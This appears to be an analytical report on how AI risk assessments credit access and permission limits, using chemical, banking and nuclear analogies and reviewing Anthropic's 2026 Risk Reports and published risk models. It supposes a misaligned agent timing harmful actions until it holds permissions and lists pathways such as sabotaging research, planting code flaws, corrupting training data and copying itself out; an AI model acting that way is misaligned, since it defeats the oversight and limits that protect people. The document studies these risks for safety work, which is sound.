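Chemical companies often estimate accident rates with a method called layer of protection analysis. An engineer starts with how often something goes wrong, then multiplies by the probability that each protection fails. The engineer can also multiply by the probabilities of other necessary conditions, such as the share of time that a dangerous reaction is running or people are nearby.

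Suppose a reactor's cooling fails once every ten years, the reaction can run out of control only during 20% of operating time, and the pressure relief system fails once in 100 uses. The expected accident rate is:

**0.1 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.0002 a year, or one in 5,000 years**

If the plant later runs that reaction 60% of the time, the rate triples, even though nobody has changed the cooling or the relief system. Using 20% also understates the rate if the cooling tends to fail while the reaction is running. If it fails only then, the true rate is five times the estimate.

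An analyst could credit a limit on an AI agent's permissions in the same way. If the agent can edit live systems during only 20% of its working hours, the analyst might cut their estimate of the expected harm from bad edits by 80%. That is reasonable for accidental mistakes if they are no more common during those hours than at other times. But unlike a cooling pump, a misaligned agent might choose when to act. If it waited until it had the permission, the limit would delay the harm and prevent little of it.

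Because these conditions change, US safety rules require plants that handle highly hazardous chemicals to review most changes before making them and to update their hazard analysis at least every five years. DOE has similar duties for the New Mexico repository. It must report planned changes to EPA, which approved two new storage areas in August 2025, according to the American Nuclear Society's *EPA approves expanded waste storage at WIPP* (2025). DOE must also regularly apply for recertification with a new probabilistic risk assessment. EPA reviews proposed changes separately, so a routine renewal can't approve one by default.

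For AI, the review before a change is the more useful of these duties. DOE applied for recertification in 2004, 2009, 2014 and 2019, and EPA expected the next application by 26 November 2026. If a model's use doubled every year, it would grow 32-fold between applications five years apart. A developer could instead redo its risk estimate before it admits a new group of users, cuts the price, raises a volume limit or adds a tool, and again whenever use has doubled. Redoing the estimate when use doubles would catch growth among existing customers, which can happen without any decision by the developer.

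### Undrawn credit and unused permissions

A bank that offers a company a $10 million credit line may have lent only $2 million so far. The company could borrow the other $8 million just as it runs into trouble, so regulators make the bank count a share of that amount, called the credit conversion factor, as exposure. At a factor of 50%, the bank counts $2 million plus half of $8 million, or $6 million.

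The US rule for national banks (reproduced by CustomsMobile) applies a 50% factor to commitments of more than one year that the bank can't freely cancel, and a 100% factor to guarantees. The EU uses five levels, from 10% to 100%, as PwC's *The EBA’s plan to tackle off-balance sheet items* explains.

For a long time, regulators counted none of the undrawn amount on credit lines that a bank could cancel at any time, such as overdrafts, as exposure. Clifford Chance's *Implementing Basel 3 final (EU, UK and US)* (2026) reports that the latest international standards raise the share counted to 10%. A bank with the right to cancel may not use it in time, or may hesitate to cut off a valued customer. The EU's banking regulator, the EBA (2025), has drafted standards on what might prevent a bank from using that right. Risk modelers need to be equally cautious about a developer's right to reimpose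 a limit, since customers may by then depend on the AI model.

One average factor can also hide large differences between crises. *A Case for AXI* (2025), a study of a proposed interest-rate benchmark, found that companies drew on their credit lines when the pandemic began in March 2020 but not when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed three years later. Even excluding credit cards, home-equity lines and similar commitments, unused credit lines equalled about 20% of US banking assets.

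Nagaraj and Lee propose counting part of an AI agent's unused permissions as exposure, using a "capability conversion factor." They expect the factor to be highest during an attack, but don't estimate it from real deployments.

Suppose an agent normally works with 1,000 customer records but has permission to open 100,000. An analyst who counts only normal use records an exposure of 1,000. Applying the lowest bank factor, 10%, to the unused access raises the exposure to 10,900, almost 11 times as much. A 50% factor raises it to 50,500. Removing the unnecessary permission to open the other 99,000 records would bring it back to 1,000.

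To apply such a factor, an analyst needs to know which permissions an agent holds without needing them. *CreepScope* (2026) proposes counting, at each step of a task, the permissions that the agent holds but does not need at that step. If an agent holds permission to make payments throughout a ten-step task but needs it only at the third step, that adds nine units of exposure, two from before the payment and seven from after it. If the agent also holds permission to delete files throughout the task but never needs it, that adds ten more. Another version of the measure weights each permission by its danger and the time the agent holds it, which makes it closer to the agent-hours that a risk model might use.

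These measures assume that someone can tell which permissions each step needed. That is easy for a payment but much harder for an open-ended programming job. The measures also show that a permissions limit can weaken without any announcement because agents keep permissions from finished work.

Banks can also use their capital to cover losses if customers draw more credit than expected. Nagaraj and Lee argue that AI developers have no comparable protection against irreversible harm, because no reserve can recall leaked data or undo a destructive action. An error in an AI conversion factor could therefore matter more than the same error in a bank's.

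### Applying the rules to an access limit

A conversion factor can also apply to a restriction on who may use a model, if the use it prevents is treated as an undrawn credit line. If the restriction removes a fraction r of exposure and the factor is c, the credit is r × (1 − c). This matches the effective-credit formula when c is one minus the average persistence. The seven access limits in the case histories imply a factor of about 62% over one year (range 36% to 78%). A 10% factor would be much too low. A bank that can cancel a credit line usually wants to stop a troubled customer from borrowing more, while a developer usually earns more by lifting the limit.

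The next table applies several rules over one year to a restriction that removes 90% of exposure. The 90-day limit and the declining schedule are examples, since no regulator has set such periods for AI. The last column assumes that use grows 4.8-fold a year, the past growth rate of traffic through OpenAI's API.

| Rule | Credit with constant use | Credit with growing use |
|---|---|---|
| Assume the restriction lasts all year | 0.90 | 0.90 |
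| Count 10% of the prevented use | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Count 50% of the prevented use | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Full credit for three months, half for the next three, then none | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Full credit for 90 days, then none | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Assume the restriction has failed | 0 | 0 |
| Effective credit at the case histories' lapse rate | 0.34 | 0.25 |

When use is constant, the declining schedule gives the same credit as the formula and is much easier to check. It is stricter than the formula when use grows, because it gives no credit in the second half of the year, when most of the use takes place. A fixed conversion factor doesn't account for growth, so an analyst would have to raise it for a model whose use is growing fast.

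Growth is also why the time limits for nuclear waste don't transfer directly to AI. Radioactive material becomes less dangerous as it decays, although some of it takes many thousands of years, so a control that covers the early years covers the worst ones. A control that lasts for only the first of three years covers 57% of the total danger if the danger halves every year, but only 14% if it doubles. Limiting the period of credit is still a sound rule for AI, but a developer can't expect most of the danger to have passed when the credit runs out.

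Enforcement differs even more. Opening the land around the New Mexico repository to drilling would take an act of Congress. The NRC requires legally enforceable controls, with money set aside outside the company's reach. Developers set most AI access limits themselves and can reverse them without asking anyone. The restrictions the US government imposed in June 2026 had legal force, but it lifted them within weeks.

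A developer could make its own limits more reliable by signing a contract that requires it to give an outside body notice, for example 90 days, before widening access. If that body could enforce the contract, then until the developer gave notice, a risk model could always give the limits full credit for the next 90 days. For later months, the model would still need one of the stricter rules.

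## How AI risk assessments treat restricted access

When Anthropic assessed the risk of misaligned behaviour by Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it left out harms from customers' use because access to the model was restricted. This gave the restriction full credit for preventing those harms. Two months later Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale, and by August its assessment again covered harm outside the company. Researchers have published several less all-or-nothing methods for estimating AI risk, but their formulas don't include a forecast of how access will change.

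### The April assessment

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covers harm a model might do on its own initiative, such as tampering with safety research in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. It excludes honest mistakes and deliberate misuse by people. Anthropic assessed how likely Mythos Preview was to attempt such harm and how likely an attempt was to get past the company's monitoring and security. It rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

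This method does not treat the amount of use as a separate factor, although Anthropic wrote that the likelihood of harm depends on usage patterns. Because Mythos Preview was not on general release, Anthropic considered the risk from outside use low enough to ignore and left out every pathway to harm that depended on outside use. This amounts to giving the access restriction 100% credit for those pathways. The passage gives no date or event that would end the exclusion.

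Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report listed eight risk pathways. Two were outside the company, where a model might sabotage research at other well-resourced AI developers or decisions within major governments. The April update kept only the other six, such as a model planting hidden flaws in code, corrupting the training data of future models, or copying itself to outside computers.

A short list of users is a weaker reason than it may seem to exclude research sabotage at other AI developers from a risk assessment. The list can leave out nearly all potential customers and still include several of the few developers that matter for this risk. According to the Project Glasswing announcement, the launch partners included Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and NVIDIA, which are among the world's best-resourced AI developers. They had agreed to use the model for defensive security, which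 probably gave it fewer chances to interfere with their research.

The access limit did little to address the remaining six pathways, because Anthropic's own staff used the model heavily for research, training and security, sometimes with little human involvement. Anthropic was more cautious about crediting limits on the model's permissions. Mythos Preview could not manage access controls, but it had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions in the assessment. Anthropic therefore wrote that limited permissions alone could not rule out any pathway.

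Anthropic also called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, but explained that its risk could still be higher by comparing it to a skilled mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because they hire the guide for harder climbs. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, object that climbers choose their risks, while most people affected by AI are more like passengers on an aircraft. Their objection concerns who accepts the risk, but under either comparison, a model with a lower hazard rate can pose a higher total risk if people give it more, and more dangerous, work.

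### After general release

Anthropic reassessed the alignment risk when it released Fable 5 in June. Its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 first rated the risk "low", which the company corrected to "very low" on 25 June. This was in the same band as the April rating, although anyone could now buy access to the underlying model.

A verbal scale can hide a change of this size. If "very low" covered every probability below 1%, for example, a risk could rise tenfold from 0.05% to 0.5% and still be rated "very low".

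Anthropic published its next full Risk Report on 14 August, 66 days after the launch. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that the report covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2", which was slightly more capable overall. The report again assessed all eight pathways. Restricting Model 2 to internal use did not exempt it from the assessment, because six of the pathways concern what a model might do inside the company.

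The August report defines risk as the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned computations, after allowing for whatever harm Anthropic prevents. It divides misalignment into three kinds: known, unknown but pervasive, and unknown and limited to particular situations. For each kind:

**risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × fraction of that harm not prevented**

A risk estimate that covers all of a model's computations should grow as people use the model more. But the expected harm includes exposure without reporting it separately, so a reader can't tell how much the estimate would rise if use doubled.

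Anthropic replaced its April exclusion of outside use with an argument that customers probably use the models less than its own staff do, and more conservatively, so the risk is lower. This is more informative than leaving customers out, but it can go out of date. If outside use were half of internal use and grew 4.8-fold a year (the past rate for OpenAI's API) while internal use doubled each year, outside use would overtake internal use in about nine and a half months. Anthropic could keep the argument current by publishing agent-hours inside and outside the company with each report.

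Fable 5's safeguards may also limit one of the outside pathways. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic as saying it added safeguards related to the development of frontier language models because it worried about speeding up AI progress. If these safeguards keep Fable 5 out of some research at other AI companies, they also give it fewer chances to sabotage that research.

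More use can also make misbehaviour easier to discover. Anthropic argued that a misaligned model would probably make many harmful attempts inside the company, and that monitoring would catch at least one. If monitoring has an independent 10% chance of catching each attempt, it has an 88% chance of catching at least one in 20 attempts, but only a 19% chance in two. A restriction that prevents most attempts therefore weakens this argument, because monitoring is less likely to catch any of those that remain.

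Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts that the monitoring is good enough. He points out that Anthropic found the first three break-ins from its cybersecurity tests only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back through its transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic discovered these transcripts in August while preparing files for METR.

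The August report raised the rating from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low" and that the change reflected uncertainty. Anthropic kept the "low" rating in its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, citing uncertainty after recent incidents. The increase was therefore not a response to more people being able to use the model.

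### Whether the April assessment was late

A reassessment helps only if it happens when access or capability changes. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, a post from April 2026, argues that Anthropic probably missed one of the deadlines in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and may have missed another. That version took effect on 24 February, the day Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally.

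| Event | What Anthropic had to publish | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| It publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those in its latest Risk Report | A discussion of how the model changes the report's analysis | On deployment |
| It determines that an internal model poses significant risks beyond those of its public models | The same kind of discussion | Within 30 days of the determination |

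Anthropic published its discussion on 7 April, when it announced Project Glasswing. But it wrote in the announcement that many partners had already used the model for several weeks. If giving them access was a public deployment, the discussion was weeks late.

One commenter replied that a "public deployment" naturally means one that members of the public can use, which Mythos Preview was not. But Anthropic cited the public-deployment rule in the system card to explain why it was publishing the discussion. The commenter suggested that this paragraph of the card might have come from an earlier system card or an abandoned plan for general release. Another commenter was impatient with this defence and argued that Anthropic should stop making ambiguous commitments. The discussion under the post includes no reply from Anthropic.

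According to the post, it is less clear whether Anthropic met the internal deadline. Anthropic published 42 days after internal use began, so it met the deadline only if it determined on 9 March or later that the added risk was significant, or if it never considered the risk significant. The policy did not define "significant" or set a date for making this determination, so a company could postpone the deadline by delaying the determination.

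The first alleged breach is more convincing, because Anthropic appears to have applied the public-deployment rule to a restricted release. But if the commenter's narrower reading is right, the policy had a worse gap, because a release to 50 outside organisations would be neither public nor internal and so would not require a new discussion under either rule.

The public-deployment rule also depended on capability. Read literally, it did not require a new discussion when Anthropic gave more people access to a model it had already assessed. The next regular report would cover the change, but that report could be up to six months away, and Mythos-class models reached the public in nine weeks.

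Anthropic's (2025) pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4 included a kind of expiry condition by stating when its analysis would also cover later models with similar capabilities and risk profiles. Opus 4.1 qualified, but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. A similar condition could cover access, for example by requiring a new assessment when the number of users or the agent's permissions exceeded a stated limit.

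Verma and Tkeshelashvili note that Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before wider internal use, but saw the most concerning behaviour only later, while monitoring that use. They therefore want regulators to rely less on tests before deployment and more on staged deployment, live monitoring and recurrent authorisation (permission that a developer must keep renewing). Under such a system, a developer would need evidence from the previous stage to justify widening access.

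Under its policy, Anthropic also aims to have independent parties review its Risk Reports. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request such a review, but Mowshowitz notes that it did not request one for the August report. Anthropic did ask Mythos 5 to compare the draft with internal documents and messages. The comparison took 24 minutes, and the model's response began by noting its conflict of interest.

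### Exposure in published risk models

Mehta's compute-at-risk score multiplies training compute by autonomy and by reach, a separate term for how widely a model is deployed. Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1. In Mehta's worked example, a company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ calculations and uses it as an internal research agent with an autonomy of 0.70. Only about 400 researchers use it, but it can write to software that feeds production systems, so its reach is 0.15. The score is 3.15 × 10²⁵.

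Mehta then uses the upper ends of the plausible ranges, 0.85 for autonomy and 0.25 for reach, because the company has disclosed too little to justify the central estimates. This doubles the score to 6.4 × 10²⁵ and puts the model in the strictest tier, which starts at 5 × 10²⁵. The example ends with a ban on adding users or tools until independent evaluators have tested the model.

If the same agent became the most widely deployed model, its reach would rise to 1 and its score would be almost seven times the original. The proposal covers only internal use for now. To assess risk over a whole year, an analyst could use the highest reach expected during that year, much as Mehta uses the top of the range when a company discloses too little.

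Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, estimate an annual risk. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Theirs concerns novices who use an AI assistant to attempt a large-scale attack:

**annual risk = attempts per year × average chance of success × damage per success**

Safeguards lower the chance of success by making novices spend time evading them. The formula uses a fixed number of attempts spread evenly over the year, so it would not account for an increase in attempts after wider release. The argument also depends on safeguards remaining effective throughout deployment. The evidence for this is the developer's own procedures and a judgment that no outsider is likely to have both the motive and the ability to remove the safeguards. This evidence is weak support for an access limit,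 because developers usually remove such limits themselves.

Clymer and colleagues also simulate a sudden failure of safeguards. With their example figures, risk takes three months to exceed the acceptable level because novices need time to prepare an attack, so a developer that responds within one month can keep risk acceptable. A developer that can respond before risk exceeds that level does not need to predict when a safeguard will fail.

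The same comparison could work for an access limit. Suppose a restricted model causes five harmful actions a month and the acceptable level is 20. If use doubles every month after the developer lifts the limit, harm reaches that level in two months. The developer must reassess and, if necessary, restore the limit within that time, so an assessment every three to six months would be too slow. The method fails for sudden harms, such as those an agent with access to live systems can cause within minutes. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast threats as an open problem.

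Murray and colleagues break misuse risk down into the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage. Their six steps are to choose scenarios, build a risk model of each, estimate the risk without AI, select indicators such as benchmark scores, ask experts how much AI would change each part, and combine the answers. One sample question asks how likely a crime group "with full access" to an AI model would be to develop a certain kind of malware, so the answer applies to a world without access limits. An analyst could allow for a limit by reducing the number of attackers who can get the AI model, but would then need a separate number for each month in which access might change.

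Banerjee and Raju's system, CENTRY, offers the most continuous method. It predicts how an AI system will behave, compares the prediction with what happens, and updates its estimates of the risk from the system's data, hardware and model. When the combined risk exceeds a set budget, CENTRY can change how the AI system uses those components. The components do not include deployment context, though Banerjee and Raju say users could add it. Even then, CENTRY would estimate the effects of wider access from behaviour after the change.

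| Assessment or method | How access enters | Exposure over time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Outside use left out | Not modelled |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Outside use judged smaller and more conservative | Not a separate term |
| Mehta | Reach, from 0 to 1 | Recalculated after each change |
| Clymer and colleagues | Attempts per year | Fixed, although estimated risk can change |
| Murray and colleagues | Attackers × attempts per year | Yearly figure |
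| Banerjee and Raju | Could be an added component | Risk changes, but there is no exposure term |

Of the six assessments, Mehta's has the closest thing to an exposure term that changes over time, which is its measure of reach. All six could include such a term, because each already produces an estimate that an analyst could calculate separately for restricted and unrestricted access.

### Five ways to credit the same restrictions

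Suppose customers would give a new agent 50 million tasks a month, and it takes one harmful action per million tasks. Over a year, the expected number of harmful actions without restrictions is 600. The developer imposes two limits:

- An approved-user list removes 80% of use. The developer says it will keep the list for six months, but can drop it at any time.
- A block on changes to live systems halves the harm from whatever use remains. Customers' own software enforces it, and their contracts require it for the whole year.

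If both the list and the block last all year, the expected number falls to 60. The table shows what an assessor would forecast under five crediting rules. For probability-weighted credit, the assessor assumes the list has an average 90% chance of being in force in the first six months and 30% in the second, and treats the block as certain to be in force. For the cap, the assessor credits restrictions with at most 75%, the ratio in the US rule for contaminated land. The last column assumes use grows 4.8-fold over the year.

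| Rule | Forecast with constant use | Credit with constant use | Credit with growing use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full credit until the stated expiry date | 180 | 70% | 63% |
| Probability-weighted credit | 156 | 74% | 70% |
| Cap set by the unrestricted case | 150 | 75% | 75% |
| Credit only for binding or enforced limits | 300 | 50% | 50% |
| No credit | 600 | 0% | 0% |

If the developer drops the list after two months, roughly as long as the original limit on Mythos Preview lasted, the actual expected number is 260. If the block also stops working at that point, the expected number is 510.

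**Full credit until an expiry date** is the easiest rule to check, and it encourages developers to make public commitments. OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-2 and GPT-5.6 were accurate enough for the rule to work in those cases. But a developer could earn extra credit by announcing a long restriction and then ending it early, so the assessor needs the developer's record of keeping to its dates, and preferably a contract that requires notice. If the developer announces no date, as with Mythos Preview, the assessor must choose a default period.

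**Probability-weighted credit** is correct on average if the probabilities are right, and it counts protection that continues after the announced date. The assessor could estimate those probabilities with the procedure Murray and colleagues use for attacks. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range, then revises these answers after a group discussion. The experts would need a full record of past restrictions, including those still in force, and some knowledge of the company's product plans. Their estimate could still be misleading if the company is most likely to lift the limit when the model is most dangerous.

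With **a cap set by the unrestricted case**, the assessor has to estimate the risk of general release from the start. If Anthropic had done this for outside use in April, it would have had an estimate to update when it released Fable 5 in June. The cap's weakness is that it treats durable and flimsy limits alike. In the example, it allows a forecast of 150, which is less than a third of the harm if both limits end after two months. To use the cap, the assessor needs a forecast of peak use and tests that resemble the public's tasks, since approved users may behave differently from the public.

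The rule **credit only for binding or enforced limits** excludes promises that a developer can withdraw at will. When the developer drops the list early, this rule's forecast of 300 comes closest to the actual figure of 260. However, technical limits can fail without anyone noticing. The Next Web reports that Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off over eleven months. Binding limits can also end quickly, as the US export controls on Fable 5 did. The assessor therefore needs evidence from recent logs or outside tests that each limit works, a list of people who can switch it off, and the terms of any contract. The rule also gives no credit for voluntary limits that last, such as the 17-month waiting list for GPT-3.

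Giving restrictions **no credit** is safest when a single failure would be irreversible, when a developer is about to publish a model's weights, or when a model might wait for wider access before doing harm. The estimate also remains usable if the developer changes its access rules. But it requires forecasting public use, which is difficult for a model the public has never had access to. If both limits last all year, the forecast is ten times too high. A developer that admits only 50 organisations would also get the same rating as one that sells to everyone, so it would have less reason to restrict access.
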